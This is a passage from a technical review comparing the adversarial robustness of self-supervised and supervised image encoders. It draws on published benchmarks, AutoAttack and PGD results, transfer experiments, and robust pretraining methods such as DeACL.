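If supervised networks are fragile because of these patterns, and encoders trained without labels mostly ignore them, those encoders might be expected to resist attacks. They do not. Li and colleagues trained all four encoders on natural CIFAR-10 images, added ordinary linear heads, and ran AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual budget for this dataset:

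| Encoder | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.00% |
| Contrastive | 0.22% |
| Masked-image | 2.33% |
| Diffusion | 3.41% |

We can't conclude much from the small lead of the last two encoders. Both involve randomness, so Li and colleagues had to use a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks. The architectures also differed. The contrastive and supervised encoders were ResNets, but the masked-image encoder was a vision transformer and the diffusion encoder was a U-Net, a type of network that outputs an image.

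Training on robust images did not help the label-free encoders either. With images from a supervised reference network, robust accuracy was 0.23% for the contrastive encoder, 2.73% for the masked-image encoder and 2.54% for the diffusion encoder. A supervised network trained on the same images had a robust accuracy of 17.63% under 1,000-step PGD but only 3.52% under AutoAttack, so PGD alone had overstated the benefit of the robust dataset. Robust accuracy also depends on the training recipe. When a supervised network was trained on a robust dataset built for ℓ2 attacks, adding random flips, crops and colour changes raised its accuracy under an ℓ∞ AutoAttack from 4.27% to 12.76%.

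### Each training method has fragile features of its own

The near-zero accuracies are compatible with the low usefulness scores if label-free encoders have fragile features of their own. In the formal definition, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label. Label-free training replaces the label with another target, which faint patterns can also predict. For example, a contrastive encoder has to distinguish each image from many others, so a faint pattern that identifies a single photograph could lower its loss even if the pattern is unrelated to the class.

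Li and colleagues tested this by extracting non-robust features from the self-supervised encoders. For the contrastive encoder, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the encoder gave it features close to those of a real photograph. To a person the result still looks like noise. For the masked-image and diffusion encoders, they adjusted the input until the encoder could recover the real photograph from it. They then trained all four kinds of encoder on each set and tested them on natural CIFAR-10 images:

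| Source of the fragile features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image encoder | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion encoder | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

A contrastive encoder trained on noise-like images reached 60.02%, but a supervised network trained on the same images with their labels reached only 18.71%. These images contain no visible photograph that could compete with the pattern, so the objection to the first experiment does not apply. When Li and colleagues started from real images instead of noise, the gap narrowed, with the contrastive encoder at 41.80% and the supervised network at 22.18%. The evidence is much weaker for masked-image features than for contrastive ones. Masked-image features worked almost as well for the contrastive encoder as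 for the masked-image one, and not very well for either.

Removing labels from the feature stage therefore does not remove the vulnerability, but it appears to change which faint patterns an attacker has to alter. Label-free encoders seem to avoid many of the patterns that supervised networks exploit, which partly supports the original hope. However, they pick up others and are about as vulnerable under a white-box attack. An ordinary head will also use any fragile feature the encoder keeps if that feature predicts the label, as in the example with features A and B.

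### Fragile patterns without a reward from labels

Other studies also give reasons to doubt that labels are the main cause. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can alter that part without changing the rest of the animal.

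Springer and colleagues tested networks trained on the mislabelled images with fixed classes, using test images built to contain only robust features. If the fragile features had no connection to the robust ones, accuracy should have been below chance, because the visible content in training pointed to the wrong class. On nine-class ImageNet, accuracy was between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the chance level of 11.1%. On CIFAR-10 it was between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above chance. If they are right about the ImageNet result, an encoder that represents dogs well is likely to respond to some fragile features of dogs, whether or not it was trained with labels.

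A one-class classifier learns to recognise a single class and reject everything else. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that small classifiers of this kind learned fragile features, such as texture, that did not always help with the task. They describe these features as an unwanted consequence of training. The idea that networks learn fragile features because the loss rewards them does not explain the unhelpful ones.

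It still holds up well for ordinary supervised classifiers, including in medicine, where *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports the same kind of features. But features that are useful on average can still fail on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation in its title, that networks are fragile because they store more features than they have neurons.

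### Whether attacks transfer between training methods

If encoders trained in different ways have different fragile features, a perturbation computed on one should often fail to transfer to another. Ilyas and colleagues had already linked transfer to shared features. They trained five architectures on images perturbed using a ResNet-50 and mislabelled, with each original class always given the same wrong label. Perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images.

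Li and colleagues computed perturbations on classifiers with each kind of encoder and applied them to the others. Perturbations transferred well among three supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3), but poorly between supervised and contrastive encoders, even when both were ResNets. The training method affected transfer more than the architecture did, as the theory predicts.

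Some of this gap comes from the way the attacker sets up the attack. In a separate test, Li and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier by raising various quantities other than its classification loss:

| What the attacker tries to raise | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 78.51% |
| The full contrastive loss, with image alterations and the extra layers used in training | 70.31% |
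| The contrastive loss without these additions | 59.76% |
| The distance between the features of the original and perturbed images | 33.20% |
| The classification loss | 0.78% |

Simply pushing the features away from their original values did far more damage than the full contrastive loss, and it needs no labels either. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between training methods is "not absolute".

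Later work with a stronger attack weakens it further. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce perturbations that disrupt the internal features of a self-supervised encoder, either DINO, which learns by matching views, or MAE. Perturbations from either one fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on more than half of the ImageNet test images, although the attack never used that classifier. The perturbation limit was 10/255, somewhat larger than Li and colleagues used, and the attack was trained on more than a million images, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But they make it unsafe to rely on a change of training method as a defence against transferred attacks. Self-supervised and supervised networks must share some weaknesses, even if a simple attack seldom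 finds them.

An attacker often doesn't need to transfer perturbations between training methods, because the encoder's weights are public. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on self-supervised encoders alone, without labels or heads, and found them nearly as effective as white-box attacks against classifiers built on those encoders.

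## Benchmarks of pretrained encoders kept frozen

Li and colleagues trained their own encoders, mostly on small images, but engineers who want a frozen encoder usually download one already trained on ImageNet. Çağatan and colleagues attacked eight such encoders, all ResNet-50s with 23.5 million parameters trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. Seven learned without labels, and the eighth is the standard supervised network from the PyTorch library.

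On ImageNet, the self-supervised encoders stayed frozen under a linear head, while the supervised network kept the head it had learned with its encoder. The ImageNet results therefore compare two-stage with end-to-end training. For the other tasks, Çağatan and colleagues froze all eight encoders and trained new heads. These were linear for nine image-recognition datasets, including aircraft models and pet breeds. They were larger networks for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and for detection, which draws boxes around objects. Each cell below gives the score on unaltered images, then the average score under attack.

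| Encoder | ImageNet | Nine transfer datasets | Segmentation (Pascal VOC) | Detection (INRIA Person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 → 38.9 | 78.7 → 36.6 | 76.7 → 19.0 | 87.4 → 17.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 → 37.0 | 79.9 → 37.7 | 77.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 80.3 → 37.8 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
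| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 80.7 → 35.6 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 79.2 → 32.4 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |

On ImageNet, four of the seven self-supervised encoders tested by Çağatan and colleagues scored two to six points higher under attack than the supervised network, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR scored lower. These results don't support the paper's claim that self-supervised models are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. Measured by the share of clean accuracy lost, SimCLR does better than the supervised network, at 53% against 55%, but DINO only ties and SwAV is still worse. On the transfer datasets, all seven beat the supervised network, although six of them also had higher clean accuracy.

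### What the averages contain

Scores of 30% to 40% look impossible to reconcile with the near-zero AutoAttack results for encoders of the same kinds. The explanation is that they are averages over 34 attacks of very different strength. Eighteen are instance attacks, which compute a separate perturbation for each image. The other sixteen are universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. These are some of the ImageNet accuracies behind the averages:

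| Attack | Supervised | MoCoV3 | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed | 73.3% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| PGD, 0.25/255, 40 steps | 35.4% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| PGD, 1/255, 40 steps | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| SSP, a universal perturbation | 9.4% | 48.6% | 23.3% |
| Average of 18 instance attacks | 31.4% | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| Average of 16 universal perturbations | 38.0% | 47.8% | 37.8% |

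Unlike an AutoAttack score, an average across attacks is higher when some of the attacks are weak. Five of the instance attacks leave the supervised network above 60% and account for about 60% of its instance average. Some of these five give up strength against the network being attacked to improve their chance of transferring to other networks.

The budgets are also small. The supplement lists them as 0.25 and 1 without a unit, but the unit must be 1/255, because *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly the same single-step scores for the same encoders at 0.25/255 and 1/255. A change of 0.25/255 is a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the image with whole-number pixel values would erase it. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is sixteen times as large. At 1/255, PGD with 40 steps reduces the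 accuracy of all eight encoders to between 0.1% and 1.2%, which is consistent with the AutoAttack results.

About three quarters of MoCoV3's six-point lead over the supervised network comes from its results on universal perturbations, and the SSP perturbation alone contributes more than a point. Resistance to universal perturbations is useful because an attacker can prepare one in advance and apply it to new images. But an attacker who has the weights and the image will compute a perturbation for that image, and MoCoV3's lead against these attacks is only 2.7 points.

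### Signs that PGD was too weak

Çağatan and colleagues found that, with a budget of 0.25/255, forty steps of PGD did less damage than one step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to six of the seven self-supervised encoders, although PGD should do at least as much. SimCLR's accuracy was 24.3% under FGSM and 26.8% under PGD. A step size too large for this budget would explain the result, because PGD would keep jumping between the edges of the allowed range. PGD was more effective than FGSM on the supervised network, so the problem probably makes the self-supervised encoders look more robust than they are.

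Gupta and colleagues attacked four of the same kinds of ResNet-50 with their own 40-step PGD and with AutoAttack. All accuracies below are for a budget of 0.25/255.

| Encoder | FGSM (Çağatan) | PGD (Çağatan) | PGD (Gupta) | AutoAttack (Gupta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.8% | 35.4% | 28.2% | 16.2% |
| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.8% | 32.6% | 17.3% |
| SwAV | 24.7% | 26.7% | 11.7% | 10.8% |
| SimCLR | 24.3% | 26.8% | 10.9% | 4.4% |

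BYOL leads the supervised network by 4.4 points under either version of PGD but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack. SwAV and SimCLR fall well behind. MoCoV3, the best encoder in the benchmark, is missing from this comparison because Gupta and colleagues tested it only as a vision transformer. It may still lead the supervised ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, but its lead would probably shrink, as BYOL's did.

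### Frozen against fine-tuned

The benchmark's tests on nine transfer datasets are its most useful part for judging two-stage training. Çağatan and colleagues first trained a linear probe on each frozen encoder, then repeated the tests with fine-tuning. Each figure is an average over all nine datasets, and the last row gives the average for the seven self-supervised encoders.

| Encoder | Frozen, clean | Frozen, under attack | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, under attack |
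|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 74.6% | 31.2% | 88.1% | 47.6% |
| MoCoV3 | 80.5% | 40.3% | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| SwAV | 79.2% | 32.4% | 88.5% | 46.6% |
| Self-supervised average | 78.9% | 36.2% | 88.3% | 48.1% |

Every encoder was less accurate when frozen than when fine-tuned, both on clean images and under attack. This counts against the idea that keeping the encoder away from the task's labels protects it. The benefit of self-supervised pretraining also shrinks with fine-tuning, from an average lead of 5.0 points to about half a point under attack, and from 4.3 points to 0.2 on clean images.

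The pattern is most extreme on the aircraft dataset. With frozen features, the supervised encoder was the worst of the eight, at 44.9% clean accuracy and 12.5% under attack. After fine-tuning, it reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 43.9% under attack, the latter being the best of the eight. A plausible explanation is that features trained to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes discard details that distinguish one airliner from another, and that fine-tuning recovers them. If so, the frozen supervised encoder's weakness under attack is partly due to features that fit the task poorly.

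In the supplement's detailed results for fine-tuned encoders, the instance-attack figures for at least seven datasets are copies of the frozen-encoder figures for aircraft. The averages printed beneath them are different and may well be correct, but readers can't check them from the tables. The universal-perturbation figures don't have this problem, and counting only those, the average self-supervised lead falls from 5.8 points to 2.5.

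Çağatan and colleagues also found that a frozen encoder's robustness on ImageNet predicts its robustness on the transfer datasets. The rank correlation between the accuracy an encoder loses on ImageNet and the accuracy it loses on the transfer datasets is 0.93. After fine-tuning, the correlation is 0.88 for universal perturbations but only 0.12 for instance attacks. An engineer can therefore choose a frozen encoder partly by its ImageNet results, but has to test it again after fine-tuning.

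They then tried to determine whether the encoder or the head was the main source of the vulnerability. For each network, they measured how much a single-step attack rotated the vector of class scores and divided this by how much it rotated the features. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 3.1 for SwAV, which lost 79% of its accuracy, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. This ratio and a similar one for the size of the shift together explained 56% to 85% of the variation between encoders with linear probes. They conclude that instability in the head dominates. The evidence is thin, since two unrelated predictors would explain about 29% of the variation among eight encoders by chance, but it is consistent with the earlier theory about large head weights.

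### Segmentation, detection and depth

In segmentation, the self-supervised encoders had almost no advantage even when frozen. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, they lost 73% to 76% of their score under attack, while the supervised encoder lost 78%. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the supervised encoder scored 16.1 under attack, and only SwAV and DINO did better, by less than a point. The detection results are less clear. The supervised encoder ranked in the middle on INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs. On COCO, a larger dataset with many kinds of object, it was the least robust of the eight, losing 67% compared with 50% to 60% for the others.

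Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks on segmentation mainly exploit the segmentation module, which would hide any difference between encoders. Another study makes it doubtful that the module is needed. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, put a single linear layer on frozen vision transformers trained with DINO and with its larger successor, DINOv2. They attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

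| Task | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, three datasets (accuracy) | 76% to 99% | 0% |
| Segmentation, three datasets (overlap with the true regions) | 27% to 83% | 0% to 6% |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.46 to 0.61 | 1.79 to 2.74 |

The head is too simple to account for much of the vulnerability, and an attack aimed only at the encoder's features damaged segmentation about as much. The size of the head could explain why the encoders in the other benchmark look so alike. Kowalczuk and colleagues left SimCLR out because its features were not good enough for segmentation with their setup. In the benchmark by Çağatan and colleagues, which put a full segmentation network on top of the encoder, SimCLR scored 75.6 on unaltered images, within three points of the best encoder. A large head trained on labels evidently makes up for much of what the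 frozen encoder lacks, so the comparison is a weaker test of the encoder.

Better features did not make the encoders more robust either. DINOv2 estimated depth more accurately than DINO on unaltered images (an error of 0.46 or 0.49, against 0.61) but less accurately under attack (2.74 or 2.60, against 1.79). Çağatan and colleagues also tested DINOv2 and the masked-image encoder MAE, and found that neither was consistently more or less robust than the other encoders. Kowalczuk and colleagues included no supervised encoder, so their results show that these frozen encoders are fragile, but not whether training with labels would have made them more robust.

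### Differences in the training recipe

The encoders differ in much more than whether their training used labels. SimCLR and MoCoV3 use the same kind of loss, yet their ImageNet averages under attack are 8.4 points apart, more than the gap between MoCoV3 and the supervised network. Something else in the training recipe therefore matters at least as much as labels do.

Augmentation is one possible explanation. Self-supervised methods depend on altering the training images, for example by cropping and recolouring them, and BYOL's developers published versions trained with fewer alterations. Without colour distortions, BYOL kept 25.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 0.25/255, compared with 39.6% for the standard version. Removing the distortions therefore moved BYOL from above the supervised network, which kept 35.3%, to well below it, and also lowered clean accuracy from 74.6% to 63.8%. Çağatan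 and colleagues describe the effect of augmentation on instance attacks as limited because the average loss over all 18 attacks rises only from 56% to 60%, but that average includes weak attacks that obscure most of the change.

Batch size had a smaller effect. Under the same attack, BYOL kept 35.3% when trained on batches of 128 and 37.7% when trained on batches of 512.

Self-supervised encoders also usually train for longer. After 100 passes through the data, MoCoV3's accuracy averaged 35.7% across all attacks, only 1.2 points more than the supervised network's. After 1,000 passes it averaged 40.5%. Clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.6%, and the share of it lost to attacks hardly changed. Longer training therefore explains most of MoCoV3's absolute lead, but not why it loses a smaller share of its accuracy than the supervised network, since it already did so after 100 passes.

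Çağatan and colleagues put more weight on the projection head, a small network that sits on top of the encoder during pretraining and that engineers then discard. They compared three versions of MoCo:

| Version | Main changes | Clean | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV1 | (original version) | 60.6% | 17.4% |
| MoCoV2 | Projection head with several layers, stronger augmentation | 67.7% | 32.4% |
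| MoCoV3 | Prediction head, larger batches, no stored examples | 74.6% | 40.5% |

They credit the jump from the first version to the second mainly to the projection head. That may be right, but the augmentation also changed, and the BYOL results suggest that augmentation matters. They acknowledge that the published encoders do not allow a fully controlled comparison.

The effect of architecture also depends on the training method. DINO did better as a vision transformer of similar size than as a ResNet-50, averaging 41.7% against 34.2%, while MoCoV3 did much worse, at 28.5% against 40.5%. The universal perturbations complicate this comparison because Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt several of them to transformers, with erratic results. One reduces every transformer to 0.1%, and three others barely affect any of them. Under the instance attacks, DINO still gains about ten points as a transformer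 and MoCoV3 still loses nearly four.

### The case against contrastive learning

Gupta and colleagues argue that contrastive learning makes an encoder more fragile than supervised training does. A contrastive encoder scales its features to length 1, so they lie on a sphere. For a training image x, an altered view x⁺ and a set of other images xᵢ, the loss is

L = −log [ s(x, x⁺) / ( s(x, x⁺) + Σᵢ s(x, xᵢ) ) ], where s(a, b) = exp(f(a) · f(b) / τ)

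Here f is the encoder, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. The loss falls when the features of the two views of x move closer together and when those of every other image move away. Wang and Isola named these two tendencies alignment and uniformity in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020). When they trained encoders whose features lie on a circle, contrastive learning spread the features most evenly around it.

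Some of the other images, called false negatives, belong to the same class as x. Suppose x is a photograph of a cat, its altered view has a similarity of 0.9 to it, another cat has a similarity of 0.8, and a truck has a similarity of 0. With τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Pushing the other cat away to a similarity of 0 lowers the loss to 0.29. Training uses no labels, so it pushes the two cats apart even though they belong to the same class. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the other images are false negatives.

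Gupta and colleagues reason that contrastive learning without labels spreads each class over a wide area of the sphere, which leaves many images close to a boundary between classes, where a small perturbation can push them across. With labels, the same loss can pull images of the same class together and push away only images of other classes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class with labels and 1.19 times without them. The claim about perturbations is the weakest step of the argument, because the distance ratio does not measure how far a perturbation can move the features.

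Their experiment is better controlled than the comparisons of published encoders. They trained ResNet-50s for 1,000 passes with nearly the same augmentation, averaged five runs, and used AutoAttack at 1/255:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with labels | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Contrastive, with labels | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
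| Contrastive, without labels | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

Comparing the two contrastive losses nearly isolates the effect of the labels, and on both datasets the encoder trained without labels was less robust. All of these differences appear only at small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the self-supervised network to 0.0%.

To test whether false negatives were responsible, Gupta and colleagues changed the loss so that it no longer pushed away images whose features were already very similar. They gradually lowered the threshold for "very similar" as the features became more reliable. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which closed about half the gap to contrastive learning with labels. Because this change uses no labels, it suggests that much of the weakness comes from the contrastive loss pushing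 similar images apart, and that a different label-free objective could avoid it.

On ImageNet, BYOL and DINO, which use no negative pairs, did about as well as supervised training or better at the smallest perturbation budget. BYOL led narrowly with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, DINO kept 51.5% under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, compared with 47.0% for supervised training and 27.9% for MoCoV3, which uses negative pairs. But the ranking changes with the budget. Under PGD at 1/255, the supervised transformer kept 27.5% and DINO only 14.1%.

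Çağatan and colleagues reply that the division between contrastive and other methods no longer holds when more encoders are included. Among their ResNet-50s, the contrastive MoCoV3 had the best average, while DINO, which uses no negative pairs, lost the largest share of its accuracy to instance attacks (64%). They also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10, both for linear probes and after fine-tuning, and found no meaningful relation to robustness. This directly contradicts the proposed mechanism, but their encoders differ in so many other ways that a real effect of class separation could easily be hidden. The two studies report very similar single-step scores for the encoders they share. False negatives probably weaken a contrastive encoder when all else is equal, as in the CIFAR experiment, but they poorly predict which published encoder will be more robust.

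## Making the feature stage robust

The encoders in these benchmarks learned from unperturbed images, and attacks at the usual budgets reduce their accuracy to almost nothing. An engineer could train the encoder on perturbed images, then freeze it and add an ordinary head. If an attack barely changes the features, it should rarely change the decision of a head with small weights. One round of robust training would benefit every task that uses the encoder, but the standard method relies on labels.

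### Adversarial training with and without labels

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

PGD approximates the inner maximum of the loss ℓ, and updating the weights θ lowers the outer average. Changing the weights makes the old perturbations obsolete, so every batch needs new ones. With ten PGD steps, the network processes each batch about eleven times per weight update.

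Both steps use the label y, but they also work without labels if ℓ is the contrastive loss on two altered views of a photograph. The attacker then perturbs one view so that its features move away from those of the other. In the earlier example with two cats and a truck, the two views of the first cat had a similarity of 0.9, and the loss was 0.69. If a perturbation lowers that similarity to 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss rises to 1.45. The weight update then moves the features of the two views back together.

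Label-free adversarial training cannot target a class boundary, because none exists during pretraining, but an attack on the finished classifier will push the features across a particular one. The training therefore has to make the features stable in general, which may not protect them in the directions that matter later.

### Robust pretraining followed by robust fine-tuning

In *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Chen, Liu and colleagues applied the min-max problem to three label-free tasks on CIFAR-10. In one, called Selfie, the network picks the patch that fills a gap in the image. In the other two, it identifies the angle by which an image was rotated or the original order of shuffled patches. The pretrained encoder supplied the first three blocks of a ResNet-50, and the remaining layers started from random weights. Chen and colleagues then trained the whole network adversarially with labels.

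Selfie pretraining improved robust accuracy by 3.83 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points over end-to-end adversarial training alone. The best ensemble reached 86.04% accuracy on clean images and 54.64% under a 20-step PGD attack.

Most of this gain did not require robust pretraining. When Chen and colleagues pretrained on unperturbed images and used adversarial training only for fine-tuning, robust accuracy was about three points above the baseline. They conclude that adversarial fine-tuning provides most of the robustness and that robust pretraining mainly saves time. The baseline took 99 passes through the data to reach its best robust accuracy, while networks with robust pretraining on a single task took 46 to 50.

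Fine-tuning uses labels to change the encoder, so the final system is not decoupled. Chen and colleagues also tried adversarial training with the pretrained blocks frozen. For two of the three tasks, this gave lower clean and robust accuracy than retraining everything.

### Robust features under an ordinary head

Several later methods make contrastive learning itself adversarial. RoCL perturbs one view of an image and trains the encoder to give the perturbed and unperturbed views similar features. ACL trains on ordinary pairs of views and on pairs in which both views are perturbed. AdvCL, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds both a view with only the image's fine detail and a training signal from an encoder already trained on ImageNet.

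All three combine contrastive learning and adversarial training in a single stage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, split them into two. Their method, DeACL, begins with an ordinary encoder trained by SimCLR, without labels or perturbations. This encoder is then frozen, and its features z for each training image become the targets for a new encoder f, which learns from the loss

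L = D(f(x), z) + 2 · D(f(x + δ), f(x))

D falls as its two vectors point in more similar directions. The first term makes the new encoder reproduce the old one's features, and the second keeps those features stable under attack. Five steps of PGD find a δ that pushes f(x + δ) away from z. After training, the engineer discards the old encoder, freezes the new one and trains a linear head on unperturbed labelled images.

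"Decoupled" in the paper's title refers to separating contrastive learning from adversarial training, but the classifier is also decoupled in this report's sense, because its encoder learns without labels and is frozen while the head is trained. The encoder itself is still trained by backpropagation through all its layers.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. They tested each encoder twice, first frozen under an ordinary linear head and then after adversarially fine-tuning the whole network with labels. AP-DPE is Chen and colleagues' ensemble pretraining. The last column gives the pretraining time in days on a single GPU.

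| Pretraining | Frozen, clean | Frozen, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (end-to-end adversarial training) | – | – | 79.86% | 46.19% | – |
| AP-DPE | 78.30% | 16.07% | 81.19% | 48.13% | 10.11 |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 23.38% | 81.01% | 47.88% | 3.18 |
| ACL | 77.88% | 39.13% | 82.19% | 49.27% | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 42.57% | 83.62% | 49.77% | 12.60 |
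| DeACL | 80.17% | 45.31% | 83.95% | 50.39% | 0.45 |

With DeACL, an ordinary head on a frozen encoder comes within a point of the robust accuracy of end-to-end adversarial training, at about the same clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with MoCo v2 in the first stage, the frozen encoder reached 46.29% robust accuracy, level with end-to-end training. An ordinary head can therefore get its robustness from the encoder, even if the encoder was trained without labels.

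The choice of attack affects this comparison. Under 20-step PGD, the frozen DeACL encoder scores 53.95% and the end-to-end network 49.89%, so an evaluation using only PGD would have put the decoupled network about four points ahead. RoCL's frozen encoder drops from 39.54% under PGD to 23.38% under AutoAttack.

Adversarial fine-tuning improves every encoder in the table, but it adds 32 points to AP-DPE and only five to DeACL. Most of the robustness of a fine-tuned AP-DPE network therefore comes from the labelled stage. Making a network robust also lowers its clean accuracy, whether or not the network is decoupled. The frozen encoders reach about 80%, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary contrastive ResNet-50 that Gupta and colleagues trained on the same dataset.

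DeACL is fast because it does self-supervised learning and adversarial training one after the other. If self-supervised learning takes ten times as many passes as supervised training, and adversarial training makes each pass seven times slower, doing both at once takes 70 times as long as supervised training, while doing them in sequence takes about 17 times as long.

Each stage can also use its own settings, whereas a single-stage method needs a compromise. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation, but when Zhang and colleagues used strong augmentation in the adversarial stage, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.31% to 6.93%.

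The encoder that supplies DeACL's targets has no robust training, so the robustness must come from the second stage. The choice of target encoder still matters somewhat. The contrastive encoders SimCLR and MoCo v2 gave robust accuracies of 45.31% and 46.29%, while BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins gave between 41.31% and 44.14%. Contrastive encoders are fragile in ordinary use, but this did not make them worse targets.

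### Which layers need robust training

Public encoders usually come without robust training, and retraining a large one adversarially takes a lot of compute. Retraining only some of the layers would take less. To find out which layers matter for robustness, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules. They trained a whole network either normally or adversarially, then reset the modules on one side of a cut-off point and retrained them with the other method, keeping the rest frozen.

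On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules made an ordinary network robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Conversely, retraining the first two modules of an adversarially trained network with ordinary training removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel tried every combination of modules in a ResNet-18 and found none that made up for early layers with ordinary training. On ImageNet, however, the middle modules mattered as well. Siddiqui and Breuel measured robustness using PGD with 200 steps and one restart, which is adequate for comparing layers but may overstate the absolute robustness scores.

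Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, moved the cut-off one layer at a time. They measured the cross-entropy loss under a 100-step PGD attack, because accuracy can stay at zero while a network becomes less confident in its errors. These are their results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the frozen layers come from a fully trained network and the later layers start again from random weights:

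| Frozen layers | Loss if the frozen layers are robust and the rest ordinary | Loss if the frozen layers are ordinary and the rest robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.05 | 1.63 |
| First 5 convolutional layers | 19.77 | 1.78 |
| First 9 | 10.74 | 2.39 |
| First 13 | 6.80 | Training failed |
| All except the head | 2.32 | Training failed |

The middle column supports the paper's title, since making the first five layers robust halves the loss. But making only those layers robust is far from enough, as Bakiskan and colleagues found no gain in accuracy under attack when only the first quarter of the network was robust.

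The right-hand column is harder to reconcile with the title. When the first five layers were frozen after ordinary training, adversarially training the rest still brought the loss down to 1.78, compared with 1.74 when the frozen layers were robust too. Ordinary early layers are apparently harmless if enough trainable layers follow them, which contradicts Siddiqui and Breuel's claim that robustness always requires adversarially trained early layers. The damage appears when about half of the network is ordinary and frozen. A loss of 2.39 is slightly worse than the 2.30 from guessing evenly among ten classes.

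Bakiskan and colleagues attribute the failures to the growth of the perturbation across layers. At each layer, they divided the change in its output by the size of its output for the clean image. In the ordinary network this ratio rose steeply through the early layers and kept rising, while adversarial training kept it lower. They ran each experiment only once, but the trend across neighbouring cut-offs is smooth enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

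A frozen public encoder with a new head corresponds to the last row of the table. If the encoder is ordinary, adversarially training the head does not make the network robust, as Xing and colleagues found, and there are theoretical limits on how much robustness any head on fixed features can recover. If the encoder is robust, an ordinary head gives a loss of 2.32, compared with 1.73 for an adversarially trained head. Both studies used labels and backpropagation throughout, so they show where supervised networks are fragile but do not test label-free ones.

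### Adapters that work on features

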